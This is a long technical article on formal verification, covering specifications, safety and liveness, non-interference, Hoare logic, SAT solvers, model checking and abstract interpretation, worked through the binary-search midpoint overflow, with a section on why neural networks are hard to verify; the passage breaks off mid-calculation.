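# Formal verification of safety-critical systems, and whether neural network components can be verified

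## What formal verification is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or larger system has a stated property for every input its assumptions allow. Engineers use it mainly where a failure can kill people or cost a great deal of money, as in flight control, railway signalling and processor design. An early example is Alan Turing's short 1949 paper *Checking a Large Routine*, which proves that a program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one and combined the lemmas into a proof of the whole. Proofs about programs still largely follow that pattern.

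### Systems, models and properties

A proof in formal verification is about a *model* of the *system*, because nobody can prove a theorem about a physical machine directly. The model is a mathematical description that keeps the details that matter and leaves out the rest. A common kind of model is the state machine, which Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, builds from a set of states (each an assignment of values to variables), the states in which a run may start, and a rule for which states can follow which. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a *property* is one claim from it, to be proved or refuted.

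*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) has a small example with all of these parts. Two processes share a buffer with room for b messages. The producer puts messages in and the consumer takes them out. The property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, this means 0 ≤ n ≤ b at every moment.

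In outline, the proof begins with the empty buffer, where n = 0 and the condition holds. The producer adds a message only after checking that n is below b, and the consumer removes one only after checking that n is above 0. Nothing else changes n, so no step can break the condition, and it still holds after any number of steps. A condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an *invariant*. The proof covers runs of any length, and every order in which the two processes might take turns, without listing them.

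Lamport's full proof takes more care because checking for room and adding a message are separate steps, and the other process can act between them. With one producer this is safe, since the consumer can only make more room. But if two producers both check when one place is left, both can find room and add a message, which overflows the buffer. That run is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the property. If someone had modelled the check and the addition as a single step, the proof would have succeeded for two producers too, but the real program could still have overflowed its buffer.

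Lamport distinguishes a formal proof, which is detailed enough for a computer to check, from an informal proof, which has to convince an intelligent and sceptical human reader.

### Testing and proof

The usual alternative to proof is testing: run the system on some inputs and look at the results. The trouble with it is a matter of counting. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asked how anyone could know that the multiplier in his university's computer worked. It took two 27-bit numbers, which makes 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds for each multiplication a test of all of them would have lasted more than 10,000 years. (In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, the same example comes out at 30,000 years, at 2^14 multiplications a second.)

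Faster hardware has since made that test feasible. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take about seven months. But operands have also grown. Two 64-bit operands give 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take about 10^22 years to test at the same rate. Any feasible test would cover only a tiny fraction of these pairs. Testing can therefore reveal errors, but it cannot establish that there are none unless it tries every input.

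A multiplier will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra argued that it must still be right for all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, and because programmers can think in terms of "the product" of two variables only if they can rely on every result. He concluded that the only hope of showing this was to reason from the circuit's internal structure.

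*Automated and Scalable Verification of Integer Multipliers* (Temel, Slobodova and Hunt, 2020) describes a tool that verifies multiplier circuits by treating the two operands as symbols. It rewrites the circuit's logic into a standard form, one provably correct replacement at a time, does the same to ordinary multiplication, and compares the two results. On a 2014 desktop computer it verified 64-bit designs in a few seconds each, and eight types of 1024-bit multiplier in under ten minutes each. The 1024-bit designs have 2^2048 input pairs, but that number hardly matters because the tool doesn't try them one by one. Proof time depends instead on the circuit's size and layout. It rose roughly 4.5 to 6 times whenever the circuit grew fourfold, and the tool had trouble with the array multiplier, whose layout is regular but highly sequential.

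### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute properties of other programs, circuits or networks. Suppose a program receives a number x between 0 and 1 and returns y = x² − x. The true values of y run from −0.25 to 0. A simple verifier might bound each term separately. Since x² and x both lie between 0 and 1, it would conclude that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains every behaviour the system can show and perhaps some it cannot.

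A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. The piecewise method is sound because the true values all lie inside the computed range, so if it proves that y stays below 2, then y does. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For the claim that y never falls below −0.1, a complete verifier would eventually return a counterexample such as x = 0.5, where y is −0.25. The piecewise method is not complete. Its range reaches up to 1, so it cannot prove that y never exceeds 0.5, although this is true, and it raises a false alarm. Cutting the inputs at 0.5 and treating each half separately brings the upper limits down to 0.25 and 0.5, which is just low enough to prove the claim, but requires doing the calculation twice.

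Usage varies, which causes confusion. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, calls an analysis complete when it raises no false alarms, a common convention among people who build bug-finding tools. Work on neural networks generally uses the definition above.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the toy program, it includes the assumption of exact arithmetic, which real processors do not provide. It usually includes the verifier too. Temel and colleagues reduced the risk of an error in the verifier by proving their method sound in ACL2, an established theorem prover. They describe the competing tools as unverified programs, only one of which produces certificates that a separate program can check. A user of their tool still relies on ACL2 and on the software that translates the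 circuit into a form ACL2 can handle. The user must also read the specification and agree that it describes multiplication.

### Safety and liveness

In the 1977 paper, Lamport named two kinds of properties of running systems. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, such as two trains entering the same stretch of track. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting train getting a green signal. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that every property that is true or false of an individual run combines one safety property and one liveness property. For example, a program that computes a result is correct if it never stops with a wrong answer, which is the safety part, and eventually stops, which is the liveness part.

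Engineers need both safety and liveness properties, because a signal stuck on red prevents every collision but lets no traffic through. A finite run of a system can refute a safety property, because the bad event happens at some point in the run, but it can't refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The airbag eventually inflates" is a liveness property, but "the airbag inflates within 30 milliseconds of a crash" is a safety property, because a finite run can show that the deadline was missed. Requirements on physical equipment usually include deadlines, so many of them are safety properties even when they require the equipment to act.

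### Why no verifier can settle everything

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. It follows that no verifier can always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. If we add a final line that divides by zero to a program with no division, the extended program divides by zero exactly when the original stops, so such a verifier could also decide whether programs stop. Henry Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to every property of what programs compute, except those that hold for all programs or for none. Engineers work around this limit in three ways. They can restrict the programs, for instance to those with finitely many states or with loops of a known length. They can accept false alarms by using an over-approximation, which always finishes but sometimes fails to prove a true property. Or they can have a person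 supply the invariant, or write the proof in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, so that the computer only has to check each step.

Verification can still succeed on particular programs. Meyer points out that existing tools prove termination for very large classes of programs, especially when programmers supply hints. In practice, the limit is often how many false alarms people will tolerate. An analyser that rejects every program is sound but useless, and in Meyer's experience people abandon a tool once irrelevant warnings make the useful ones hard to find. If he had to choose, he would still accept false alarms over missed errors, which seems right for safety-critical work.

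### A neural network as a program

A neural network is also a program, and on paper a very simple one. Its basic operation is a weighted sum: multiply each input by a number called a weight, add the results, and add a constant. A function then follows that lets the network compute more than straight lines. The most common choice is *ReLU*, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Albarghouthi's smallest example is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), a network with one input and one output. In practice many such operations sit side by side in a layer, and a layer has the form ReLU(Ax + b), as in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), where x is a list of numbers, A a table of weights and b a list of constants. Stacking layers gives the whole network. With two layers of ReLUs it is

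f(x) = A₃ · ReLU(A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

For an image classifier, x holds the brightness of every pixel and f(x) holds one score for each possible label; the highest score wins.

Properties can be written in the same notation. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), the standard question is whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in some region C. This form also covers comparisons between scores. If f is the "stop sign" score minus the "speed limit" score, the question becomes whether "stop sign" always scores at least as high as "speed limit" in that region.

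Turing's obstacle does not apply to such networks because they have no open-ended loops. As Albarghouthi notes, even recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, repeat their loop only once per item, so one can write the repetitions out in full. In a ReLU network, each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, and once those choices are fixed the formula is linear and easy to analyse. A verifier could in principle check every combination, but 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300 of them, about 10^90, so the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

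A neural network differs from other software in its weights, which no programmer writes. *Training* adjusts them from random starting values. An algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. Anyone can read the resulting code, which consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, but reading it reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. A conventional brake controller might contain a line that applies the brakes when the distance falls below a limit, and a reviewer can find and question that line. In a network, the corresponding behaviour, if training produced it at all, is spread over thousands or millions of weights. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and found that one reason for turning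 to formal methods is that inspecting the design, a routine way of checking ordinary programs, does not work for networks. Training is also not designed to give a network the kind of structure that Dijkstra wanted programmers to give their programs so that a proof would be possible.

Testing also works poorly, and the clearest evidence is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Albarghouthi mentions photographs in which changing a few pixels alters the label, and 2018 research by Eykholt and colleagues in which light vandalism to a stop sign could cause a vehicle to miss it. Simple arithmetic explains part of the effect. If every weight in a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels is 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the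 sum typically moves by about 0.1. If the direction of each change matches the sign of its weight, the sum moves by 10. A tester who adds random noise to images could therefore run very many trials without coming near the change that an attacker can calculate.

There is good reason to want proofs about neural networks, but there is often no specification to check them against. A multiplication circuit can be compared with the mathematical definition of multiplication, but, as Albarghouthi observes, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. The network in a car or an aircraft is also usually one component among many, surrounded by conventional software and hardware to which the older methods still apply. The question is which guarantees still hold when one part of the system has been trained rather than programmed.

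## Deciding what to prove about software and hardware

People usually come to verification with a vague worry that a program will crash, give a wrong answer or leak a password. But a proof needs a precise claim, and that claim is easy to get wrong, even for a familiar program such as one that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order.

The specification for a sorting program needs two conditions. No number in the output may be larger than the one after it, and the output must be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Together, these conditions leave exactly one correct output for every list of numbers. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes omitting the second condition as a common mistake among newcomers to verification. Without it, a program given [1, 6, 7, 2] could return [1, 42, 100] and still meet the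 specification, because that list is in order. A program that always returns the empty list would also pass.

A specification can also require too much. If the second condition required the output to equal the input, no program could meet the specification on an unsorted list, so no sorting program could be proved correct. Goldweber and colleagues call a specification too weak if it allows some behaviour its author would reject, and too strong if it forbids some behaviour the author wants. A failed proof usually reveals a specification that is too strong, although an engineer may first spend days looking for a fault in the program. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof can succeed even when the program does something the author would reject.

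Many specifications combine a *precondition*, which must be true when the program starts, with a *postcondition*, which the program guarantees when it finishes. Sorting needs no precondition, but binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list, requires the list to be sorted already. If the list is unsorted, binary search guarantees nothing about its result.

### From crashes to correct answers

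A paper from AdaCore sets out four properties to prove about a quicksort routine written in SPARK, a language designed for verification: the routine causes no runtime errors, it terminates, its output is a permutation of its input, and its output is in ascending order. Termination is a liveness property, so it needs its own proof.

Runtime errors include dividing by zero, producing a number too large to store, and memory errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers can use to take control of a program. Proving that these errors never happen is attractive because the property is much the same for every program, so nobody has to write a specification from scratch. But a program with no runtime errors can still give wrong answers, as the routine that always returns the empty list does.

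*Functional correctness* means that the program does what its specification describes on every permitted input. It rules out wrong answers only in the respects that the specification mentions. The sorting specification doesn't limit running time or memory, so a slow method can satisfy it. If the items are bank transactions sorted by date, it doesn't fix the order of two transactions from the same day. It also doesn't prohibit the routine from sending a copy of the list to an unauthorized recipient.

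Calling a system "verified" does not specify which of these properties has been proved. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reports results from an AI system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's solutions to a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

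The usual way to state that a program keeps a secret is *non-interference*: the secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider sees. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) defines it over pairs of runs that finish. If two runs start with the same public inputs, they must end with the same public outputs, whatever the secrets were. In symbols, for all runs r and s,

public_in(r) = public_in(s) ⇒ public_out(r) = public_out(s).

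A single run can't show whether a program satisfies non-interference. Suppose a program receives the secret number 7 and prints 7. It might print 7 every time, which reveals nothing, or it might print whatever the secret is. Both programs produce the same run, and only a second run with a different secret can distinguish them. Non-interference therefore falls outside Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness, which covers only properties of single runs. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later gave the name *hyperproperties* to properties of sets of runs. *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022) gives a more everyday example, a limit on a program's average response time over all its runs. This is a hyperproperty because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

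Engineers can often reduce the two-run problem to checking an ordinary safety property by *self-composition*, a technique that *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) traces to Barthe and colleagues. They join the program to a copy of itself, give both copies the same public inputs and let the secret inputs differ. Non-interference then means that the two copies never finish with different public outputs, which is a safety property of the combined program. The combined program can have up to the square of the original number of states, so a million states can become 10^12.

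Programs that make random choices need a different definition. A program that ignores its secret and prints the result of a coin toss leaks nothing, but it violates the condition above because two of its runs can differ. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) instead uses generalised non-interference. For any two runs, there must be a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second, so that anything an outsider sees is compatible with every secret. This is harder to check, because proving a violation means finding two runs and showing that no suitable third run exists. The definition also misses probabilistic leaks. A program that prints a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and flips it otherwise satisfies the definition, because either output is possible with either secret, yet an outsider who sees the output can guess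 the secret with great confidence.

Strict non-interference is too strong for many useful programs. A login screen, for example, has to reveal whether a guessed password is right, which depends on the secret. The specification must therefore list the leaks it permits. The Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's cloud servers, has a proof of this kind. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes its confidentiality property as a form of non-interference, relative to a defined observer and with exceptions for permitted disclosures. The engine's developers also proved functional correctness, termination, the absence of memory and runtime errors, and *integrity*, which here means that operations on one virtual machine cannot affect the private state of another.

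### Constant running time

Whether a program leaks information depends on what an observer can see. Suppose a program compares a guessed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. If the observer sees only "right" or "wrong", the program reveals no more than it must. But an observer who can time the program precisely enough can also tell how many letters matched before the first difference. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26^8 possibilities, about 209 billion. With the timing information, the observer can find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

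Cryptographic programmers therefore aim for *constant time*, which means that secrets do not affect the running time. Despite the name, a longer message may still take longer to encrypt. Running time is awkward to reason about directly, so the usual specification instead requires that secrets not affect which branches the program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or the operands of instructions whose duration varies, such as division on many processors. This is non-interference with an outsider who can also observe these details, so the same two-run methods apply.

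A proof about a model of a system depends on the model's assumptions. A compiler can turn constant-time source code into machine code with a branch that depends on a secret, so a proof about the source doesn't automatically apply to the compiled program. Modern processors also execute some instructions speculatively, before it is clear they are needed, and the discarded work can leave measurable traces. A proof based on a model that omits this behaviour can't rule out attacks that exploit it.

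### Why security has so much use for proof

Proof is worth more in security than in most fields because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a program fails only when a 50-bit number in its input has one particular value. Random tests find that value about once in 10^15 runs, so at a million tests a second the first failure would take about 30 years on average. If the number is noise from a sensor that the program reads once a second, the flaw will probably never matter. But an attacker who can read the program may find the value in the code and need to send it only once. Testers have better methods than random inputs, such as tools that steer inputs towards unexplored code, but attackers can use them too and need only one flaw that the testers missed.

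AI has recently made that search much easier. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November, the organizations that assign ID numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

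Attacks have not grown at the same pace. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports nearly the same rate for flaws found with AI (14 out of 1,061). Defenders also find many of the flaws. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The surge is better evidence about testing than about attackers, because widely used software still contained very large numbers of flaws after its makers had tested it.

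Several companies now hope to remove such flaws by having AI prove software correct. Cade Metz of the New York Times notes that someone must first specify how the software should behave, and that even then its designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

### Writing down the attacker and the environment

A security proof holds against a stated attacker. The *attacker model* specifies what the attacker can see, can do and cannot do. A classic model for messages sent over a network, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in the early 1980s, lets the attacker read, block, replay and forge any message but not decrypt one without the key. In a state machine, such an attacker is another process that can take any step the model allows at any time, and the property must hold whichever steps it takes.

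Assuming a stronger attacker gives a stronger theorem but usually makes the proof harder. For the Nitro engine, the main threat is another customer's virtual machine. In confidential computing, customers also distrust the cloud provider's own software, so the model must allow that software to interrupt the protected program between any two steps and tamper with anything the hardware does not protect.

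Hardware and physical surroundings need the same treatment. For example, a train's doors must not open while it is moving. A first attempt to specify this might be "the doors stay locked unless the measured speed is zero". An engineer can prove that the control software satisfies this property, but passengers' safety depends on the actual speed. The specification therefore also needs the assumption that the sensor reads zero only when the train has stopped. This assumption fails if the sensor counts wheel turns and the wheels lock on an icy track, because the sensor then reads zero while the train slides. If the assumption is written down, a reviewer who knows about ice can object to it, and the designers can add a second sensor that doesn't depend on the wheels.

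The full claim is thus that the property holds if the assumptions do, and the assumptions become part of the trusted base. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions behind the Nitro proofs. It also states that the proofs cover the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.

### Testing the specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what its author had in mind. *Sort*, a textbook chapter on verifying a sorting program, quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." But engineers can test a specification, and they can do much of that testing before they start a proof.

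The assumptions should not contradict each other. If one line of the train specification assumes that doors close within three seconds and another that they take at least five, no real train satisfies both, and every property follows, including false ones. A quick test is to use the verifier to try to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions alone. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. The verifier may fail to find a contradiction that exists, so it is better to find a concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions at once. A related fault is a rule of the form "if A, then B" where A can never happen. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified financial contract in which part of the specification had this fault and hid a serious flaw.

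Draft specifications can also be checked against examples. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) test each draft on about ten inputs with known answers. For each input, the precondition should accept the input, the postcondition should accept the right answer, and a random search should find no other answer that the postcondition accepts. One draft was for a program that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list. It required that *if* the program answers "true", the list has this form. The search found that the draft also accepted "false" for [1, 2, 3], so a program that always answers "false" would have passed. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it. The method found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two published collections. The random search suits only tasks with a single right answer, because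 a correct specification that allows any route between two cities would fail it.

Goldweber and colleagues also use a cruder check that needs no examples. It flags a specification if the postconditions never mention the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. The faulty sorting specification is flagged for the first reason. On six real verified systems, the check and the follow-up work it prompted uncovered five specification bugs. Two were in an Amazon encryption library, where a routine that returned a single zero byte for every message would have met the specification for encryption. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, but the proof would not have caught a bad update.

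Once a program exists, engineers can introduce faults on purpose and check whether the verifier detects them. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) uses 32 faulty versions of a financial contract to check that the proof fails for each, which tests the prover as well as the specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates the idea and applies it to 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of the faults. The undetected faults take work to interpret, because some changes make no difference to what a program does. In a sample of 284, 157 were harmless for this reason, 77 exposed weak specifications in five programs, and the rest were unclear. The review took one person eight hours for 24 short programs. Three of the five weak specifications repeated the sorting mistake: they required everything in the output to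 belong there, but not that everything that belonged there was in the output, so a program that returned an empty list would satisfy them.

*Sort* recommends stating a specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. It defines "sorted" once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions. The equivalence proof can catch a mistake in either definition, and it lets the author use the first for the proof about insertion sort, where it is much easier to work with. It cannot catch an omission that both versions share. If the author forgot to require that the output be a permutation of the input, the equivalence proof would still succeed, even though a function that always returns the empty list would meet the specification.

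## Proving a program or circuit correct

In the binary search below, low and high are the first and last positions where the item could still be.

```
low = 0
high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] < item: low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > item: high = mid - 1
    else: return mid
return "absent"
```

The line that computes mid contains an error. An ordinary integer in Java has 32 bits and ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A larger sum *overflows*, which means that Java subtracts 2^32 from it and gets a negative number. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, the true sum is 3,500,000,000, but the computed sum is −794,967,296 and mid becomes −397,483,648. No list has an item at that position, so the program crashes.

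*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports this error in Bloch's own search routine for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley had published the same calculation in *Programming Pearls* in the 1980s, with a proof and tests. His proof assumed that the line averaged two numbers and rounded down, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for the fixed-size integers that programs use.

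The usual fix is mid = low + (high − low) / 2. Four widely used methods can find the error in the original line and prove the corrected line safe, but they need different amounts of human help and fail in different ways.

### Hoare logic

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts into a set of rules for reasoning about program text. The basic statement is a triple, now usually written

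{P} C {Q}.

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards.

The rule for assignments works backwards from the condition Q that must be true after x := f. Replacing every x in Q with f gives the condition that must be true before the assignment. For example, if x ≤ 10 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it, so x must be at most 9.

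The midpoint should satisfy low ≤ mid ≤ high. Applied to the original line, the assignment rule gives the precondition

low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high.

For mathematical integers, if low ≤ high, then low + high is at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high, so halving the sum and rounding down gives a result between low and high.

On a computer, however, addition can behave in different ways when the sum overflows. Hoare's paper lists three: the program may fail to complete the operation, the sum may be set to the largest representable number, or it may wrap around. If Java set the sum to the largest number, mid in the example would be 1,073,741,823, which is below low, and a search for an item near the top of the list could repeat the same step forever. C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined. In 2008, Bloch revised a suggested fix for C after a reader pointed out that it still added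 two signed numbers whose sum could overflow.

If overflow stops the program, the triple holds trivially, because it promises nothing about runs that don't finish. Verifiers therefore usually add a separate condition that every intermediate result must fit. With low and high not negative, the original line is safe exactly when

low + high ≤ 2^31 − 1.

Nothing in the program guarantees this. The corrected line needs only 0 ≤ low ≤ high. The difference high − low then lies between 0 and high, so it fits. Halving it and rounding down gives a number between 0 and high − low, and adding low gives a midpoint between low and high. The midpoint therefore fits and is inside the range.

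It remains to prove that 0 ≤ low ≤ high whenever the program reaches this line. That requires the rule for loops:

if {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}.

B is the loop's test, S its body and I an invariant. A suitable invariant for binary search is that low ≥ 0, high < length, and the target, if it is in the list at all, lies between low and high. This is true at the start. If the item at mid is too small, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore doesn't exclude the target. The argument for high is symmetric. The invariant guarantees 0 ≤ low, and the test guarantees low ≤ high. When the loop ends without finding the target, low is greater than high, so the range is empty and "absent" is the right answer.

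The loop rule does not prove that a loop ends. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves that the quotient and remainder are right. The theorem also covers y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever and never returns a result. To prove termination, one needs a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In binary search, the size of the remaining range, high − low + 1, is such a number.

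Hoare's formal proof for the division program, with its two assignments and short loop, takes twelve lines, and he called such proofs excessively tedious. Tools such as Dafny's verifier now do the tedious part. The programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the program, and the tool applies the rules and passes the resulting conditions to a solver. Choosing the invariant is usually the hard part, and these tools mostly leave it to the programmer.

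### SAT and SMT solvers

A *SAT solver* takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also accepts formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. To prove a property, an engineer gives the solver a formula that combines the assumptions with the negation of the property. Any values that make this formula true are a counterexample. If none exist, the property holds under those assumptions.

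For the midpoint line, the question is whether any 32-bit numbers satisfy

low ≥ 0, low ≤ high, and low + high > 2^31 − 1,

with the last sum calculated exactly. One way to answer it is to turn each number into 32 true-or-false variables, one per bit, and to describe addition as a circuit does, column by column with carries. A column passes on a carry when at least two of its three inputs are 1, namely the two bits and the carry from the column to its right. Neither number is negative, so both have 0 in the leftmost column, which holds the sign. The sum overflows exactly when a carry arrives there.

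Let a and b be the bits of low and high in the next column, where a 1 is worth 2^30, and let c be the carry into that column. An overflow requires at least two of the three to be true:

(a or b), (a or c), (b or c).

The condition low ≤ high adds (not a or b), because high can't have a 0 in this column if low has a 1. Each of these bracketed expressions is a *clause*, and all of them must hold.

Most modern SAT solvers search by *clause learning*. Aalto University's *Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) SAT solvers* describes a cycle of guessing a value, working out what it forces, and learning from any contradiction. Suppose the solver guesses that b is false. The clause (a or b) then forces a to be true, but (not a or b) forces a to be false. The solver traces the contradiction back to these two clauses. Because the same contradiction would arise whenever b is false, the solver adds the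 new clause (b) and never has to try b = false again.

To a programmer, the learned clause means that if b is true, high is at least 2^30, or 1,073,741,824. This is why the error stayed hidden for so long. As Bloch explains, it shows up only in lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

SBV, a library that passes questions from Haskell programs to SMT solvers, includes this line among its examples. Given 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the solver returned low = high = 2,147,483,647, which makes mid −1. The documentation for a newer version of SBV shows a different answer, low = 1,073,741,832 and high = 1,107,296,257. Both are valid because the solver can return any values that make b true. For the corrected line, SBV found no overflow and proved that the result always matches the same calculation in 64 bits. These results cover about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs of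 values.

The first of those counterexamples can't occur in a real search, because the last position in the largest possible Java array is 2,147,483,646. The solver received only one line and one assumption, so it couldn't rule out values that the rest of the program never produces. Someone has to check which values can occur, or give the solver more of the program.

Chip designers use the same technique to compare an original circuit with an optimised one. They give both circuits the same inputs and ask the solver for an input on which the outputs differ. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) lists this *equivalence checking* among the solvers' successful applications, along with model checking of hardware and software. The running time is hard to predict. It can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and large multipliers are notoriously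 difficult, which is one reason Temel and colleagues rewrote multiplier circuits into a standard form instead.

### Model checking

*Model checking* examines whole runs of a system, described as states and transitions. A state of the search program consists of the list, the item, the values of low, high and mid, and the next line to execute. Each transition executes one line.

*Temporal formulas* describe what should happen over a run. "G p" means that p is true at every moment, and "F p" means that p is true at some moment, now or later. Two properties of binary search are

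G (if the program is about to read a[mid], then 0 ≤ mid < length) and F (the program has finished).

The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Engineers can nest the operators. For example, G (if a train requests the track, then F (the signal turns green)) means that every request eventually gets a green signal.

The simplest kind of model checker starts from the initial states and follows every transition until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it returns the run that led there. For example, suppose a binary search is looking for an item in the upper half of a list of two billion items. It starts with low = 0 and high = 1,999,999,999, so mid is 999,999,999. The item there is too small, so low becomes 1,000,000,000. The next sum is 2,999,999,999, which wraps around, and mid becomes −647,483,648. A programmer can replay this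 run, which makes it more useful than a pair of numbers that might never arise. Apalache's *Entry-level Tutorial on the Model Checker* uses the same error to show the overflow, the out-of-bounds array access it causes, and a search that fails to finish in the expected number of steps.

The search may have too many states to cover. A list of 16 numbers of 32 bits each has 2^512 possible contents before the program starts, and ten processes with 100 states each can have up to 10^20 combined states. Engineers often shrink the model to make the search feasible. With 4-bit integers, whose largest value is 7, a list of seven items is enough to reveal the midpoint error. The search can reach low = 4 and high = 6, whose sum of 10 wraps to −6, so mid is −3. But a pass on the small model would not have proved anything about 32-bit numbers.

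A more powerful remedy works with sets of states instead of single ones. The formula 0 ≤ low ≤ high describes all 2.3 × 10^18 pairs in a few symbols. A *symbolic* model checker stores a set as a formula, or as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. It calculates the successors of the whole set at once, adds them to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing.

Bounded model checking looks only at runs up to a chosen length. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, replaces a loop with copies of its body. According to CProver's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, finding errors within five passes takes five copies, each nested inside the one before. A SAT or SMT solver then checks the resulting loop-free program. The CProver manual applies this to a binary search over 16 items, where the user had to supply a limit on the number of passes because CBMC could not work one out. CBMC can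 check whether the limit was high enough, and if it was, the result is a full proof. Each pass of a binary search leaves at most half of the range, so even the largest Java array needs no more than 31 passes. A flight controller's main loop has no such limit, so a bounded check rules out only violations within the chosen number of passes.

*Counterexample-guided refinement* starts with a crude model and adds detail only where a proof needs it. Suppose a tool has to prove low ≤ mid ≤ high after the corrected line, and its first model records only that low is not negative. That model allows low = 5 and high = 2, which gives mid = 4, outside the range. The tool checks this counterexample against the real program and finds that it can't happen, because the loop stops once low exceeds high. It then adds low ≤ high to the model, and the proof succeeds. The same check would have confirmed a real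 counterexample. For some programs, the tool keeps adding facts and never reaches an answer.

### Abstract interpretation

The fourth method gives up exactness from the start. *Abstract interpretation* runs a program on over-approximating descriptions of sets of values, the simplest of which is the interval, as in the earlier example of x² − x. Let M stand for 2^31 − 1, and suppose the analyser knows only that low and high both lie in [0, M]. For the original line it calculates

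low + high: [0, 2M].

The upper end doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the analyser raises an alarm, and the alarm is justified.

For the corrected line it goes one operation at a time. Call the difference d and its half h.

- d = high − low: [−M, M]
- h = d / 2: [−1,073,741,823, 1,073,741,823]
- low + h: [−1,073,741,823, 3,221,225,470]

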